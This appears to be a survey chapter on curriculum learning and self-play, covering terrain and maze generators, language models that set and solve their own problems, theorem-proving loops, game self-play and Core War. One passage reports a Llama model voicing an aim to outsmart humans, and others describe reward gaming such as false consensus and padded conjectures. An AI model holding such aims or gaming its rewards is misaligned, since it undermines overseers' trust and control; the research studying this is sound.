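The broadest recent comparison suggests that some of the benefit comes just from starting with easy levels. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) trained five simulated four-legged robots with 14 curricula. The table gives success rates for one robot, the Unitree Go1, on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty and on terrain types not used in training, such as regular stairs and trenches.

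| Training terrain | Random terrain | New kinds of terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Random, full difficulty | 34.9% | 30.2% |
| Random, one tenth of full difficulty | 61.6% | 38.6% |
| Harder after success, easier after failure | 62.3% | 45.8% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% |
| Replay by learnability | 45.1% | 40.5% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% |

Making every level easy helped about as much as adjusting the difficulty on random terrain, but adjustment added another 7 points on new kinds of terrain. The adjustment rule uses no regret estimate or opponent, and legged-robot researchers already use it.

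No method was best everywhere. Across the five robots and four sets of levels, the simple rule was among the best methods in 13 of 20 comparisons and ACCEL in 11. Training on random levels at full difficulty was never among the best methods, and PAIRED was among them only once. A version of PAIRED in which the two students imitate each other did best on the robot Spot but almost never succeeded on the Unitree Go2. Some robots were still improving when training ended, so longer runs could change the ranking.

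Researchers haven't agreed on what a teacher should measure. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability, while *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses positive value loss. Neither measure accounts for whether a level is new, so a teacher may keep choosing similar ones. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) describes two remedies. One compares the environments themselves, and the other, the 2025 method CENIE, looks for situations the student has rarely met. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026) returns to a trained teacher, which uses information about the student's current policy to choose environments. The teacher learns partly from synthetic records of training, so it needs fewer real students.

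### What the generator can build with

A teacher can change the world to avoid the kind of dead end that hide-and-seek reached, but it can only use the parts that people have given it. In the maze generators, those parts are blocks, a starting point and a goal. Successful agents trained with both PLR and ACCEL learned to follow a wall on one side, which works in any maze whose walls are all connected. Once an agent has learned this, a larger maze of this kind takes longer to solve but doesn't require a new strategy.

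The robots' terrain has eight adjustable settings, such as slope and stair height. One robot, the W01-TEK, reached the end of the range for rough ground, downhill slopes and downward stairs under 13 of the 14 curricula, so the generator could not make those three settings any harder. Three of the other robots solved at most 5 per cent of random levels at full difficulty, so their own abilities limited them more than the generator's range did.

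When Wang and colleagues introduced POET, they argued that competition over a fixed task could never lead to general intelligence and that the environments must change too. However, they expected POET to continue only as far as its range of environments and computing power allowed. Its courses consisted of gaps, stumps and rough ground. *Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledges that this narrow setting, and the lack of a general measure of open-ended progress, made POET's potential hard to judge.

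Adding opponents widens the range of environments a teacher builds. When Samvelyan and others trained agents with MAESTRO, which chooses opponents and environments together, the laser-tag arenas gained more walls and the racetracks sharper bends, though the games themselves stayed the same.

With these teachers, the generator's building blocks therefore limit what a learner can learn, rather than the rules of one game. This can be a large improvement, since a few simple parts may combine into more problems than any learner can master, as the stones in Go do. But more levels help only while some of them require new skills. People can raise the limit by adding more kinds of parts, and language models that write problems in words or code have far more parts to use than generators that rely on blocks and slopes.

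## Language models that set and solve their own problems

Language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, can write problems in words or code and then try to solve them. Several groups have used one model as both proposer and solver, with rewards intended to keep the problems neither too easy nor too hard. This is a newer form of the game that Alice and Bob played with a simulated body.

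### One model in two roles

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the problems concern short Python programs. The solver may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. For the first two kinds, the loop works like this:

1. The proposer reads a few earlier problems and writes a different program, along with an input.
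2. A computer runs the program twice. It rejects the problem if the program crashes, uses forbidden software packages or gives two different outputs. Otherwise it keeps the output as part of the problem.
3. The solver attempts the problem several times, and the computer checks each answer.
4. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns more the less often the solver succeeds, but nothing if the solver never succeeds.
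5. Reinforcement learning updates the single network that plays both roles.

Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it. But the model had already learned a great deal about programming from pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text.

The proposer and solver are rivals. If the solver succeeds in a share p of its attempts, its average reward is p and the proposer's is 1 − p, leaving aside penalties for wrong or badly formatted answers. These rewards add up to 1, so the game is effectively zero-sum as long as the solver sometimes succeeds. If the solver never succeeds, the proposer also earns nothing, so it can't win by setting impossible problems, as a hostile maze generator can by walling off the goal.

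### What the proposer earns

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, applied the idea to maths questions in ordinary language, using separate networks for the two roles. No computer works out the right answer. The solver answers each question several times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct. Here p is the share of answers that match the most common one, whether or not it is right. The rewards are

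Absolute Zero: 1 − p, or 0 if p is 0 or 1

R-Zero: 1 − 2|p − ½|

In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to use software tools, for instance to book a flight and a hotel. Their difficulty reward is 1 if the solver succeeds between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and it falls smoothly outside that range. The table compares the three for a problem with eight attempts.

| Successful or matching attempts | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Tool-R0 |
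|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | Cannot occur | 0 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

R-Zero always counts at least one match because the most common answer matches itself. Even if all eight answers differ, p is 1/8 and the proposer earns 0.25. R-Zero can also reward a bad question. If the solver gives the same wrong answer four times and other wrong answers four times, the proposer earns the full reward of 1, and the solver may then train on the wrong answer.

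R-Zero's reward is highest when half the solver's answers match, much like the learnability measure p(1 − p) for mazes. A repetition penalty lowers each question's reward by the share of the batch that is similarly worded, so if 32 of 128 questions are alike, each loses 0.25. Without the penalty, the solver's average maths score fell from 49.1 to 45.8.

It isn't clear which reward is best. *SPICE* (2025) compared several in one system, where R-Zero's reward gave an overall score of 43.6 and Absolute Zero's gave 40.7. But when Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) used a reward like R-Zero's in Absolute Zero, accuracy fell by 2 per cent (*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*).

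### Comparison with human-written problems

Absolute Zero's best-known result is for Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a programming model with about 7 billion adjustable settings. Its score rose from 40.2 to 50.4. This score is the average of a coding score from three benchmarks and a maths score from six. The final score was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on problems that people had collected, though that model had started from a different version of Qwen. The next table compares models that started from the same point.

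| Starting model | Before training | Absolute Zero | Best result with human-written problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

Absolute Zero was clearly ahead in one case and slightly behind in two. The projects in the last column also used different problems and training methods, so the differences don't come only from who wrote the problems.

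R-Zero raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven maths benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.9. The same reinforcement learning method with human-labelled problems reached 50.6. Training with R-Zero first and then on the human-labelled problems scored 2.35 points higher than training on the human-labelled problems alone. Tool-R0 raised the score of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on five tests of tool use from 24.9 to 47.8, while the same model trained on the best of four existing datasets scored 46.1.

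In these tests, problems set by the models are therefore about as good as human-written ones, and occasionally better. Even equally good problems are useful, because people don't have to write them.

Much of the improvement doesn't depend on the proposer learning. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 45.4, achieving four fifths of the full gain. In Tool-R0, a frozen proposer produced almost three quarters of the gain. In R-Zero, it produced two thirds for the 8-billion-parameter model but only one third for the 4-billion-parameter model. The rest of the gain is the best estimate of what an adapting proposer adds.

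Zhao and colleagues also found that the Llama model occasionally produced worrying reasoning, including a stated aim of outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They conclude that such a system still needs human oversight even though people no longer choose its problems.

### What happens without the filter

The check that a program gives the same output twice looks like a minor precaution, but *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) found that training in Python failed without it. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict programs' outputs and varied three things:

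- With the filter, only programs that ran and gave a repeatable output entered training. Without it, any readable proposal did.
- The solver's reward depended either on the true output or on how many of its own 16 answers agreed.
- The proposer's reward depended on how often the solver's answers differed from the true output, or from the output the proposer had claimed.

They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operations on whole numbers. Every valid program in this language has exactly one answer.

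| Filter | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
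| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

When the reward depends on agreement among the solver's answers, the solver can converge on a wrong one. Suppose ten of its 16 answers to a problem are 7 and six are 8. Each 7 earns 10/16, or 0.625, and each 8 earns 0.375, even if 8 is correct. Training makes 7 more likely, so perhaps 13 answers agree next time. Once all 16 agree, each earns 1. Training relies on differences in reward within the group, so it can no longer correct the error. In the unfiltered Python runs, the solver was earning nearly the full reward within about 200 steps while getting almost everything wrong.

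Pu and colleagues found that bad problems receive high rewards and therefore do harm, because a solver's answers can most easily agree with one another on problems that have no definite answer.

A reward based on the true output didn't prevent collapse in Python either, but for a different reason. The proposer began writing programs whose output depended on chance details, such as the order in which Python stored a set. The computer's output was only one of several possible answers, so the solver learned nothing from being checked against it. The small language doesn't allow such programs, so solvers rewarded for matching the true output stayed near their starting accuracy there even without the filter, but solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse.

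In the Python task, with a solver rewarded for agreement and no filter, training reached false consensus in fewer steps with a better-informed proposer, whose reward used true outputs rather than its own claims. Pu and colleagues explain that this proposer writes clean, well-structured programs, which the solver agrees on more quickly. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that ambiguous problems are the easiest to agree on. In the small language, the run with the better-informed proposer ended with higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18, so the effect may be specific to the Python task.

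The researchers also let through a fixed share of the programs that should have failed the filter. With a 5 per cent leak, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but its test accuracy barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20 per cent leak, but only 0.004 with a 40 per cent leak. The average on a broader mix of tests did not show this collapse, as it remained slightly above its starting level.

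### Running out of useful problems

Learning stopped even with a perfect filter. In the Python run with true rewards, the solver improved quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer supplied new problems. It improved more slowly until about step 440 by practising on stored problems, then stopped improving. Late in a run with the strict filter, fewer than 1 per cent of proposals qualified for training.

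Unlike the hiders, the loop did not exhaust its game, because Python allows endless programs. Pu and colleagues attribute the ceiling on its progress to the proposer's limited ability to find new problems of suitable difficulty. Loosening the filter didn't help. They suggest occasionally adding problems from outside, which would make the loop less independent.

Tool-R0 roughly doubled the score of a model with half a billion parameters, from 15 to 31, but raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter model only from 44 to 49. Larger models do seem to keep improving for longer. When Acikgoz and colleagues extended training from three rounds to five, the smaller models usually peaked around the third round and then levelled off or declined slightly, while the 3-billion-parameter model was still improving at the end. Five rounds are too few to tell whether it would have continued to improve.

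R-Zero's decline was sharper. Its smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round. The 4-billion model improved for three rounds and dropped in the fourth. As the questions got harder, the accuracy of the solver's most common answer fell, by one count from 79 to 63 per cent in three rounds. Wrong answers can't be the whole explanation, because in a separate check the smallest model began to decline when 71 per cent of its training answers were right, while the 4-billion model was still improving at 49 per cent. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on its own output also makes it less varied and reinforces its biases.

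Using separate networks to set and solve problems helped in both projects. With one network for both roles, Tool-R0's score fell from 47.8 to 30.4, and R-Zero's performance peaked after one round. Acikgoz and colleagues think that learning to invent varied tasks conflicts with learning to carry out precise instructions when one network does both. Absolute Zero improved with a shared network, so separate networks aren't always necessary, but it had a computer to check the answers.

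Newer projects mostly keep R-Zero's alternating training and change the task, the roles or the reward. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a similar loop to train agents that search for information. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a third role that writes code to draw pictures for visual problems, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), the proposer also earns a reward when several solvers disagree, and *Learning What to Practice* (2026) uses a diagnosis of the solver to guide the next questions. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (October 2026) argues that a solver's uncertainty is a poor guide to which problems will teach it to use tools, because the solver may be uncertain about a question that no tool would help it answer.

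### Conjectures and proofs

Formal mathematics has the most reliable filter, because a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* ranks such checkers above all other ways of judging a model's work and finds that systems with more reliable checks improve more.

The argument for having programs invent theorems as well as prove them predates the current models. *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) described a hypothetical competition in which programs try to prove 100 known theorems and the unsolved Goldbach conjecture. Once a program had proved the 100, small improvements would bring it no closer to proving Goldbach's conjecture, so the competition would have nothing more to reward. The paper proposed making the search for new statements part of the game.

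In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) use a language model as both conjecturer and prover. The conjecturer learns to write statements that the prover can barely prove. However, *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on a few topics, even when the starting theorems are varied.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, worked out when such a loop can keep growing. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two if any prover of a given type would find them about equally hard. Under their assumptions, the number of provable theorems grows exponentially if every finite group of theorems has enough links leading out of it. At 10 per cent growth per round, for instance, 100 theorems would become about 11,700 after 50 rounds. But the new theorems could all be longer and longer arithmetic problems, so Chen and Li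 also measure how many further theorems lie within a few links of those the prover knows. This number is larger when the prover's knowledge is more varied.

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran the loop for much longer than earlier projects. They gave a 7-billion-parameter prover 3,323 problems in Lean. For each unsolved problem, the conjecturer wrote a simpler, related one. A third copy of the model, the guide, scored the new problem for relevance and clarity. The conjecturer's reward was this score multiplied by a reward for difficulty.

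Without the guide, more than 80 per cent of the conjecturer's problems came to have conclusions that joined several statements with "or", compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the original problems, and their conclusions became almost ten times as long. The prover could solve many of these problems, and the conjecturer earned reward for them, but they helped the prover less with the original problems. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the prover would eventually solve 67.1 per cent of the originals with the guide and 65.5 per cent without it. A conjecturer that never saw the unsolved problems gave no advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning.

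The researchers set the guide's standards by reading problems from a long test run, identifying faults and rewriting its instructions to penalise them. People had also chosen the 3,323 targets. This loop lasted longer partly because people gave it a direction.

With another training method, the solver became so consistent that it solved each problem either always or never. The conjecturer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning. This is another case of disengagement, caused by the solver's loss of variety rather than by one side becoming too strong.

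### New abilities or old ones?

The case that these loops mainly draw out existing abilities rests on what happens when the original model gets many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability q per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^k

Training can make a model more reliable while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves one problem 10 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent, and training changes these rates to 60 per cent and zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 6 to 30 per cent. With 200 attempts at each, the original model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

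Chae and colleagues found a much milder form of this pattern when they tested Absolute Zero's smaller coding models. The trained models did better than the originals with few attempts and worse with many, but the second difference was not statistically significant. The safest reading is that training did not detectably widen the range of problems the models could solve.

Chae and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that self-play can't reach solutions to which the original model gives no probability, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only the answers a model sometimes produces. This is true but rules out little, since a language model normally gives almost any text some tiny probability. AlphaGo Zero's initial network could also have played a brilliant game by chance, but it didn't yet know how to play Go. What self-play can reach therefore depends on whether the loop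 can build up steps that make a very unlikely solution likely.

Absolute Zero's results fit the view that the models already had most of the ability. A coding model with 14 billion parameters gained 22.8 points in maths after training only on programs, and larger models gained more. The model could have learned general habits of careful reasoning from the programs, but it is unlikely to have learned much mathematics. The results for the small artificial language, which pretraining had not covered, also fit this view. The filtered loop raised accuracy there only from 0.53 to about 0.6, compared with 0.14 to about 0.7 in Python. The two tests differ in difficulty, so this comparison is only suggestive.

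The strongest evidence for new ability comes from the long Lean runs. In 8 million attempts, guided self-play solved almost 10 per cent of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved in 4 million. But Bailey and colleagues selected these problems because ordinary training had failed on them, so another ordinary run might have solved a few too. Their estimate that self-play's eventual solve rate is 7 per cent higher than ordinary training's avoids this selection problem, but it depends on extending the curves beyond the data.

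They also report that the 7-billion-parameter prover overtook a related model with 671 billion parameters. The larger model had four attempts per problem. The smaller one had trained on the same problems and needed 6.3 million attempts, or about 1,900 for each original problem. This shows how far a small model can get with many attempts at the same problems, but it doesn't compare the two models' general mathematical ability.

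A better test would give the original model, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and a model trained with self-play the same number of attempts at problems that none of them had trained on. If the self-play model solved problems that the original model still missed after thousands of attempts, it would be hard to argue that pretraining had already supplied the ability in any useful sense.

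## Language models that compete in games and write competing programs

When one model sets problems for another, something has to check that the problems are sound. In an ordinary game, the rules determine the winner, so neither side can earn a reward from a meaningless problem. Some researchers train a language model by having it play such games, which changes its weights (the adjustable settings of its network). Others leave the weights unchanged and have the model write programs that compete in its place.

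### Adversarial Taboo

In one word game, an attacker knows a secret word and tries to steer the conversation so that the defender says it without realising. The attacker may not say the word. The defender can announce a guess, which wins the game if it is right and loses it if it is wrong. *Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence* (2019) tested a program as the attacker against native English speakers, and the program often won, even when the speakers knew the rules.

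In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained two open models on the game. The models could not reliably follow the rules at first, so they began by imitating games that OpenAI's GPT-4 had played against itself. They then went through three rounds of self-play, learning from the winner's side of each game. The researchers mixed in ordinary instruction-following examples to preserve the models' general language ability.

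The smaller model's combined score on eight tests, mostly of reasoning, rose from 49.2 to 52.6. Imitating GPT-4 gave 1.1 of these 3.4 points. Further training on the ordinary examples alone added another 1.0, which leaves about 1.4 points for self-play.

To test whether competition mattered, Cheng and colleagues also trained models on Twenty Questions and Guess My City, where the players are not opponents. Both models scored below the original model. But in Twenty Questions the drop came from the imitation stage. Self-play then raised the score by 1.4 points, nearly as much as the first round of Taboo did, so the comparison doesn't show that the gains from Taboo depended on having an opponent.

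### SPIRAL

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, dropped the imitation stage and used three simpler games: noughts and crosses, a three-card game called Kuhn poker, and a negotiation in which two players trade resources they value differently. One model plays both sides and writes out its reasoning before each move. The reward R depends only on the final result and is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

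The two sides may not have equal chances, since moving first is an advantage in noughts and crosses. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average b of the results for each role in each game, and trains on the difference:

b ← 0.95b + 0.05R

advantage = R − b

If the first player averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. If the second player averages −0.4, a win counts as 1.4 and a loss as −0.6. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing within roughly 200 training steps. Its maths score fell from 35 to 12 per cent.

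The table gives average scores on eight tests, six of them in mathematics. The middle column is for models that imitated 25,000 games that a larger model won.

| Starting model | Before training | Imitation | SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

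Liu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that never changed. Training against random moves failed completely. Training against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite helped at first, but the gains levelled off, and reasoning improved less than it did with self-play, where the opponent keeps improving. The wrestling experiments did not compare fixed opponents with improving ones.

They also cite the win rates, which are weaker evidence than the reasoning tests. The model trained against Gemini went from winning no games to winning 62.5 per cent, which they interpret as exploiting a fixed opponent. The self-play model kept winning about half its games against a version from 16 steps earlier, which they interpret as continued learning. But ordinary learning also raises the win rate, and a steady win rate can hide a cycle, as with Cliff and Miller's pursuers and evaders.

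### How a card game might improve mathematics

Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, so the other two games together added only about one point. Players of this three-card game find the right move by working through the possible cases and comparing their average results, a habit that also helps with many maths problems. For example, a player who holds the lowest card and faces a bet will lose one chip by folding or two by calling.

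Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to classify the model's written reasoning. They found case-by-case analysis in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of maths solutions late in training. Calculations of expected value appeared in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of maths solutions. These figures fit the idea that reasoning habits carry over from games to maths, but they don't show that the habits caused the higher scores.

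Part of the improvement probably came simply from learning how to take part in a game properly. Before SPIRAL, Qwen3-4B-Base did worse against Gemini 2.0 Flash than random moves did at noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker. At Pig Dice, a game outside the training set, it won 0.2 per cent of games before SPIRAL and 99.8 per cent after. But a standard version of the model that had learned to follow instructions already won 97.6 per cent. SPIRAL also made much less difference to models that had already had more training, as the last two rows of the table show.

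There is little to discover in the games themselves. Perfect players always draw at noughts and crosses, and Kuhn poker has a known equilibrium. Liu and colleagues report that the gains began to level off after extended training, as you would expect if the model had learned most of what it could from such small games.

### Later tests of the idea

A win-or-lose reward is the same whether a model wins through reasoning that is useful elsewhere or a trick that works in only one game. In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) therefore had GPT-4 also score the reasoning. Enumerating cases scored higher than applying a rule such as "King beats Queen", and the system reduced the effect on training of games won by such rules. It also rewarded reasoning that developed from one turn to the next.

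When Feng and colleagues ran SPIRAL's published code for comparison, the trained model scored 45 per cent on the AMC-23 maths competition test, below the untrained model's 50. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42 to 62. The test has only 40 questions, so the drop is a difference of two answers. In the same rerun, training raised the score on another maths test from 24 to 42. The broad finding still holds, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Stratagem, which adds GPT-4's judgement to the competition, reached 60 per cent on AMC-23.

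In the newest experiment, *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language models invented 26 new games. Fixed code handles the rewards and hidden information, so a faulty game can't corrupt them. A second model writes its own version of each game from the same rules, and the system rejects the game if the two versions ever give different results.

Here the learner first imitated a larger model's games and then trained by self-play. The table shows average scores on 13 tests. All the models that trained by imitation used the same amount of text for it. The comparison in the second column used logic, tracking and maths problems.

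| Starting model | Before training | Imitation, no games | Imitation, GameSmith games | Then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |

Most of the gain comes from imitating the larger model, and self-play adds 0.3 to 2.8 points. That seems to conflict with SPIRAL, where self-play from the start beat imitation. The results are compatible if both methods draw out similar habits, because whichever comes second has less to add. For Mistral-Nemo, ordinary problems worked better than games.

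With the number of recorded games held constant, increasing the variety from four kinds of game to 23 raised the score for Qwen3-4B-Base from 59.1 to 63.5. Adding more recorded games beyond about 1,000 made no difference. Li and colleagues think the new games helped with mathematics partly because players use arithmetic to score their hands and goods, which is a simpler explanation than a general gain in strategic thinking.

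*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) takes competition out of the language model's own training by turning the decisions of trained game-search programs into a fixed collection of reasoning examples. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) analyses a form of self-play without games as a kind of imitation. The method's scores stopped improving after the third of six rounds.

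### Rivals written in code

A language model that writes a program can change strategy in one step, for example from circling an opponent to predicting its path. A neural network trained through ordinary self-play changes gradually and may never make that switch.

Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, tried this on Car Tag, in which a fast pursuer that turns slowly chases a slower evader that can turn freely. The evader's score is the share of 1,000 time steps that it survives, and the pursuer gets the rest. They compared four ways of producing 250 programs for each side:

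- The basic version keeps one program per side and asks the model to improve it after seeing the result of a contest.
- The novelty version keeps every program that differs from the earlier ones, however badly it plays.
- The combined version also keeps new kinds of program, but makes each similar program compete with its nearest neighbour for a place.
- The control asks for another program without revealing any results.

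The combined version had the best balance of variety and quality. Its pursuers used methods such as tree search and simulated evolution, while good evaders mostly predicted where the pursuer was heading and moved away. Its best programs matched or beat human-designed ones.

However, the control also produced strong pursuers, and the differences between the methods' best programs were not statistically significant. Dharna and colleagues suspect that the model already knew the relevant control methods from textbooks and public code, in which case the competition mainly helped select among known ideas. In a second test, which involved extracting a password from a guarded chatbot, feedback mattered much more.

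### Core War and the Digital Red Queen

Core War, a programming game from 1984, is less familiar to a language model. Programs called warriors share a circular memory of 8,000 cells and take turns executing one instruction each, and the last one running wins. A warrior can copy itself, search for opponents, or scatter instructions that end any process that runs them. Code and data share the same memory, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's program or its own.

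Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, named their method after Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis. The method works like this:

1. Start with one warrior.
2. Have a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write new warriors and alter existing ones.
3. Run each candidate in a battle with all the earlier champions.
4. After many attempts, add the best candidate to the list of champions and begin another round.

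At each moment, the warriors still alive split that moment's points equally. If one warrior dies halfway through a two-warrior battle worth two points, it gets 0.5 points and the survivor gets 1.5. This rewards both staying alive and eliminating others early.

Within each round, an archive preserves variety by sorting warriors into a grid according to how many processes they start and how much memory they use. Each cell keeps only its best warrior, so a weak but unusual warrior survives long enough for the model to build on it. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, the search did worse, especially in later rounds.

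They first ran one round against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the resulting warriors beat or tied with 283 of the 294. This measure is generous, because a human warrior counts if any one of the new warriors beats or ties with it. On average, a single new warrior beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent. Still, a warrior that the model wrote without search beat just 1.7 per cent, so testing and selection contributed a great deal.

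The longer experiment used separate runs started from 96 human warriors. Over successive rounds, the champions beat or tied with a growing share of 317 human warriors, whose results played no part in selection. One of the best champions beat 80 per cent of them and tied with another 4 per cent. The number of three-warrior cycles also fell by 77 per cent when new warriors faced up to ten past champions instead of only the latest.

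### Why change slows down

A champion's behaviour also changed less from one round to the next as a run continued. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose, as a simplification, that a warrior's score is its average result s against each past champion, with s between 0 and 1. If its average against t champions is F, adding one more changes the average by

(s − F) / (t + 1)

A warrior that averages 0.6 against nine champions and scores nothing against a tenth still averages 0.54. Each opponent added to the list has less effect on the average, since the second can change it by up to a half and the hundredth by at most a hundredth. If the list is long, a new trick that defeats everyone may therefore provoke little response. Fictitious play slows down for the same reason, and AlphaStar's league partly avoided the problem by choosing difficult opponents more often.

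The slowing change therefore doesn't prove that Core War has run out of strategies. Kumar and colleagues also started each round's search with the old champions, which made it easier to keep an existing design.

### One good strategy, or no new ones?

Champions from separate runs also came to behave more alike, though their code stayed as varied across runs as before. A long list of opponents doesn't explain this convergence by itself. Kumar and colleagues compare it to mammals and insects evolving eyes independently. The trend was weak and visible only across many runs, and on the best-fitting curve, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

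"Behaviour" here means a warrior's list of scores against the human warriors, and good warriors' lists have to be similar. Two warriors that each beat 28 per cent of opponents may not beat any of the same ones, but if each beats 85 per cent, at least 70 per cent of all opponents must lose to both. Some of the convergence therefore follows from the warriors getting better. The measure also can't distinguish between two quite different methods that beat the same opponents.

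This convergence is good if the goal is a robust warrior, since later champions cope with more unfamiliar opponents. It also fits the spinning-top picture, which predicts fewer distinct ways to play well than to play moderately. But it is discouraging for anyone who wants endless invention, because improvement increasingly means doing the same job more reliably. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* similarly distinguishes improvement against a fixed standard, which tends to converge, from open-ended improvement, which also changes the standard. Digital Red Queen keeps the standard for winning fixed even though the opponents change.

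The present evidence is not enough to tell whether new methods had stopped appearing. Finding out would require comparing how champions win, for instance by copying themselves or by bombing, as well as which opponents they beat. Kumar and colleagues propose evolving many warriors at once instead of adding one fixed champion per round. Opponents would then keep changing, but the cycles that the list of old champions suppressed might return.
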